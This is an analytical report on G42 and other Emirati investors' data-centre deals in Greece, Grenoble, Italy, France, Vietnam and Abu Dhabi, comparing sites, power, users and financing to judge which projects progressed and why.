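Mohamed Hassan Alsuwaidi, the UAE's investment minister, and Dimitris Papastergiou, the Greek minister of digital governance, signed the Greek memorandum in February 2024. Both were still in office when G42 came to Athens in October 2026. The announcement, which Zawya published, describes a framework for investment in data centres with a total capacity of up to 500 MW. The ministries also planned incentives and knowledge sharing but named no site, developer or budget.

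The 500 MW the two ministers proposed was more than three times all the other new data-centre capacity planned in Greece over the following five years, which the same announcement put at 139 MW.

The Greek newspaper Kathimerini reported that the investor behind the memorandum was ADQ, the state company that Alsuwaidi had also represented in the €4 billion initiative of 2022. ADQ had about €200 billion in assets and was linked to Zero Two, a company founded in spring 2023 to build data centres and other digital infrastructure. Kathimerini also noted that the memorandum had no precise timetable and that ADQ had made similar agreements with Egypt, Azerbaijan and the Philippines. ADQ seems to have been collecting options in several countries, and it could pursue whichever looked best.

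No data centre in Greece is publicly known to belong to ADQ or Zero Two. They may have studied sites and quietly dropped the idea, or they may still be working on one. Even without an announcement, it is fairly clear that the 500 MW in the memorandum has not been built, because Greece has only about 30 MW in operation and 40–60 MW under construction or well advanced, by the trade association's count. Together these are less than a fifth of 500 MW, and they certainly did not all come from the memorandum.

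Timing doesn't fully explain this. The Kozani project is planned to take 44 months, including two years of construction. At that pace, a project announced in February 2024 would open in October 2027 and would have been under construction for more than a year by now. Kozani is the only known Greek project close to that size, and its prospective tenant is Amazon.

The 12.5 MW centre that DAMAC is building at Spata with Public Power Corporation is the best candidate for a small contribution. An official could count it because the memorandum's aims included bringing public and private organisations together. However, DAMAC is a private developer from Dubai with no evident connection to ADQ, and the centre's capacity is 2.5% of 500 MW.

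The G42 agreement may also be a late result of the 2024 memorandum. A similar case in France gives this some support. Core42 announced a cluster in Grenoble in 2025, and the head of DataOne, which houses it, traces the deal to a framework that France and the UAE signed in 2023. An agreement between ministers can therefore take a year or two to produce a project.

But Infocom's *Η G42 του Άμπου Ντάμπι, ο Όμιλος Κοπελούζου και το σχέδιο* (2026), a detailed account of the G42 plan, does not connect the two. If ADQ had spent two years studying Greek sites and passed the results to G42, the partners would probably have named at least a region or a capacity. Instead they started again with less detail about the plant than the ministers gave in 2024. Their agreement is better in one respect, because it names two companies that know how to build and run a data centre, whereas the earlier one gave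 a size but named no developer.

### Grenoble

On 10 February 2025, during an AI summit in Paris, G42 announced that Core42 would install AMD accelerators in DataOne's data centre in Grenoble. AMD said the companies expected full operation by mid-2025. DataOne's chief executive, Charles-Antoine Beyney, promised to deploy the machine within 20 weeks, which meant the end of June. Oreus, a French consortium working with Core42, then announced 8,500 accelerators by that summer and an investment of more than €800 million, according to ActuIA's *The OREUS Consortium Announces the Commissioning of One of Europe's Most Powerful*.

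The best evidence of what happened next is the sworn testimony that Beyney and two Oreus managers gave to a French parliamentary inquiry on 29 April 2026. The transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 34* (2026), gives an unusually clear account of a Core42 project in Europe. DataOne owns the building, in the suburb of Eybens, and supplies electricity and cooling. Core42 owns the servers, has signed a ten-year contract for a fixed amount of power, and has reserved the whole site. The first phase consists of five halls containing servers.

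It is less clear whether the cluster was working. Beyney told the inquiry that his was the only large AI data centre in France that was both financed and operational. But later in the hearing he said how many people the site would employ "when" it was operational, and that he bought electricity on one-year contracts because consumption was still building up. Some of the servers were probably running, with the site still far from full ten months after the deadline. In November 2026 *Accelerate Your Sovereign AI Journey Today*, the sales page for Core42's cloud service, listed France among the regions where customers can run their work. Core42 is therefore probably selling computing from Grenoble, though this doesn't show that all 8,500 accelerators are in use.

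Customers were also slow to arrive. In December 2025 Core42 said its Grenoble deployment supported work for companies and the public sector. Four months later Oreus, which wanted to bring in French companies and public bodies, was still negotiating for the right to run some of the halls. Its technical director called the talks an arm-wrestling match. Beyney thought Oreus might end up with one or two halls, and Oreus's chief executive, Laurent Choukroun, conceded that Core42 could in theory give the space to someone else because it owned the machines. Greek ministries and banks might have the same problem, so if they want guaranteed capacity in a Greek plant, it would be better to ask for it before Core42 buys the accelerators.

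Grenoble is also much smaller than one might expect of a "supercomputer". At 2 kW each, 8,500 accelerators need 17 MW. Data Center Dynamics' *G42 and DataOne to establish AI data center in France* gives a similar figure, 15 MW, for the initial combined capacity of DataOne's two French sites. The €800 million is about €94,000 per accelerator, nearly twice the €50,000 assumed earlier for a plant in Greece. Perhaps Oreus included building work or later phases, or rounded up.

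DataOne wants to expand Eybens to 200 MW, which looks much harder than the first phase. A protest group called Stop DataOne says that the expansion requires a new very-high-voltage line, and that by March 2026 DataOne had published no impact study and the public had not been consulted (Attac Isère's *Stoppons le supercalculateur I.A. d'Eybens*). The group is not neutral, but Beyney didn't dispute the 200 MW figure when a member of the inquiry raised it. Core42 installed its servers fairly quickly because the building already existed. To add the other 185 MW or so, DataOne faces the same problems with power lines and neighbours as a developer in Attica.

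### Larger plans in Italy, France and Vietnam

G42 signed the Colosseum memorandum in Milan in May 2025 with iGenius, now called Domyn. According to G42, the partners planned to install thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, which Core42 would run. CNA reported a budget of $1 billion over five years and said that G42 would be the main financier of the first phase. If the whole budget were spent on computers at €50,000 per accelerator, it would buy about 18,000 accelerators, enough to use 36 MW of power. The site had not yet been chosen, and an Italian minister said only that there were "strong chances" it would be in Apulia.

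Seven months later Core42 wrote that it had "collaborated with Domyn to build Europe's largest AI compute cluster". The cluster was almost certainly unfinished at that point, because in May 2026 Core42 still described its Italian deployment as under way. Core42's sales page also doesn't list Italy among its regions, though that could be because Domyn is keeping the whole cluster for its own models. Colosseum has probably moved beyond the memorandum, since Core42 raised trade finance partly on the basis of its Italian and French projects. It is unclear how many accelerators are installed, or where.

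The agreement in Lombardy is more relevant to Greece because it involves Khazna and an energy company. On 11 July 2025 Khazna and Italy's Eni signed a preliminary agreement to form a joint company and build up to 500 MW of IT load at Ferrera Erbognone, south-west of Milan. Khazna would lead the design and construction. Eni already has a large gas-fired power station there, so the partners began with a site and a possible source of electricity, neither of which Copelouzos Group has announced. In October 2026, 15 months later, Infocom still described Khazna's role as depending on a final deal. Fifteen months isn't very long for a 500 MW project, but it suggests that Khazna needs more than a few months to reach a definitive agreement, even with a well-placed energy partner.

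The UAE's largest promise in Europe is a French campus of up to 1,000 MW. Fortune reported in February 2025 that the French presidency estimated its cost at €30–50 billion, but no investor had committed that much. In May 2025 the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, the French state bank Bpifrance, the AI developer Mistral and Nvidia announced a joint venture for a 1,400 MW campus near Paris. They planned to start building in the second half of 2026 and to open in 2028. Having a partner like Mistral, which trains large models and needs a lot of computing, is a much better start than only listing sectors that might use the campus. It is unclear whether construction has begun.

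In Vietnam, G42 signed a framework agreement in February 2026 with FPT, the country's largest IT services company, and Viet Thai, a retail group best known for coffee shops. AAP's *G42 and Vietnamese Consortium Commit to Build National AI Infrastructure* (2026) says the agreement establishes the project's legal, financial and regulatory framework. But the framework was not yet complete. The same text lists steps the partners still had to take, including obtaining approval for public cloud services, dividing the work between public and private customers, and starting on the sites.

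The commitments to buy up to $1 billion of computing are the strongest part of the Vietnamese deal, but "up to" sets no minimum, and the partners didn't say who would have to buy. FPT has relevant experience, as it already runs two large AI computers, one of them in Vietnam. Nothing public shows that building has started at any of the three locations.

### Stargate UAE

G42 has moved much faster at home. When G42 and its partners launched Stargate UAE in May 2025, they expected the first 200 MW to go live in 2026, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae.

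Several people, not all of them from G42, have since reported progress. In February 2026 the contractor ALEC told the Dubai stock exchange that the building structures were up and that mechanical and electrical work was well under way (Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*). In May the UAE's ambassador to the United States said the first advanced chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). He was referring to the whole country, so the chips may have gone to another data centre. In August a Khazna executive told Khaleej Times that the company would hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year. It had stored hundreds of pieces of equipment on site before the war with Iran could interrupt deliveries.

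The war has changed the later phases. Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target in a video in April, and in September Reuters reported that the UAE would replace the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*. The first phase is going ahead, but its progress was still described as unclear in a late October column in Abu Dhabi's The National, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). As of early December, there was no public report that it had started operating. Even if G42 misses the date by a few months, building 200 MW in about two years would be very fast.

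The estimated cost of the whole 5,000 MW campus has also risen. In January the UAE's AI minister put it at more than $30 billion, about 50% above the previous spring's forecast, according to Cabral (2026), *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*. That is roughly $6 million per MW, close to the Kozani rate for a building and far too little to include the chips.

Electricity explains much of the speed. State-backed companies in the UAE plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, and two of them are building a 1,000 MW gas plant specifically for data centres, The National reports. The country also had four nuclear reactors running before anyone proposed the campus. Talal Al Kaissi of Core42 says in Khaleej Times' *How Barakah nuclear plant gave UAE a head start* (2026) that starting a nuclear programme for the campus would have taken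 more than ten years. In Greece, Khazna would have to queue with other applicants at the network operator. Its speed in Abu Dhabi is therefore good evidence that it can manage a big construction site, but doesn't help much in predicting how soon a Greek data centre could open.

### What separated the faster deals from the slower ones

The next table shows what the partners of each deal could point to when they announced it, or soon afterwards.

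| Deal | Site | Power | User of the computing | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grenoble | Existing building | In place for the first phase | Core42, for ten years | Core42 bought the servers |
| Stargate UAE | Abu Dhabi campus | Planned by the state | OpenAI | No breakdown, but building began quickly |
| Colosseum | Probably Apulia | Not announced | Presumably Domyn | G42, for the first phase |
| Lombardy | Named | Eni's power station nearby | None named | None announced |
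| Campus in France | Near Paris, named later | Not announced | Presumably Mistral | Cost estimate only |
| Vietnam | Three, unnamed | Not announced | Commitments of up to $1 billion | Not announced |
| Greece, 2024 | None | None | None | ADQ interested |
| Greece, 2026 | None | None | Sectors only | None |

An existing building with power seems to have made the most difference abroad, in the United States as well as in Grenoble. Two Core42 clusters in Buffalo, New York, show that the company can install and run large machines outside the UAE. Both appear in TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by measured performance. One uses more than 9,000 AMD accelerators and stands on a data-centre campus belonging to the energy company TeraWulf (Middle East AI News' *Core42 unveils Maximus-384 supercomputer, ranked 20th worldwide*). The other uses Nvidia chips and ranked 18th in the world in June 2026,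 well ahead of Greece's DAEDALUS.

Khazna has no comparable record. It operates only in the UAE, so a building in Greece would be among its first abroad. This is probably the most important difference between the Athens plan and the projects Core42 has completed, because the plan depends on both companies.

It also helps to have a user for the computing, though not necessarily an outside customer. In Grenoble, Core42 promised to pay for all the power for ten years while the French companies that might use it were still negotiating. G42 could do the same in Greece if it wanted a European site badly enough. The risk would be considerable, and G42 seems more likely to take it for 15 MW than for 100 MW.

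An investor's wealth explains little about whether these deals went ahead. ADQ could easily have afforded a Greek data centre in 2024, and the completed Emirati takeovers in Greek energy and health care suggest that Abu Dhabi does spend money when there is a business to buy. Investors who have committed money to a specific site are rarer. Beyney complained that French banks, in his experience, would lend only once a data centre was finished and working. If Greek banks are equally cautious, G42 or Copelouzos Group would have to finance much of the early work itself.

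These comparisons are too weak to support a percentage. There are only seven cases, with several investors, and some factors occur together, so it is hard to say whether Grenoble advanced because it had a building, because it was small or because Core42 paid. Most of the deals are also less than two years old. At Kozani's pace of 44 months, none of the new buildings abroad would be open yet even if everything had gone well, and outsiders can't easily tell a slow project from an abandoned one. Companies also announce progress more readily than they announce cancellations.

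G42 could get started in Greece most quickly by copying its approach in Grenoble. Core42 could rent a hall from a company that already has a building and a grid connection, install a few thousand accelerators and sell computing capacity. It would not need Khazna, and Copelouzos Group could contribute little unless the group bought a suitable building. But few Greek data centres could take 135 kW racks without a refit, so Core42 would probably have to find a half-finished building or an old industrial one with a large power supply.
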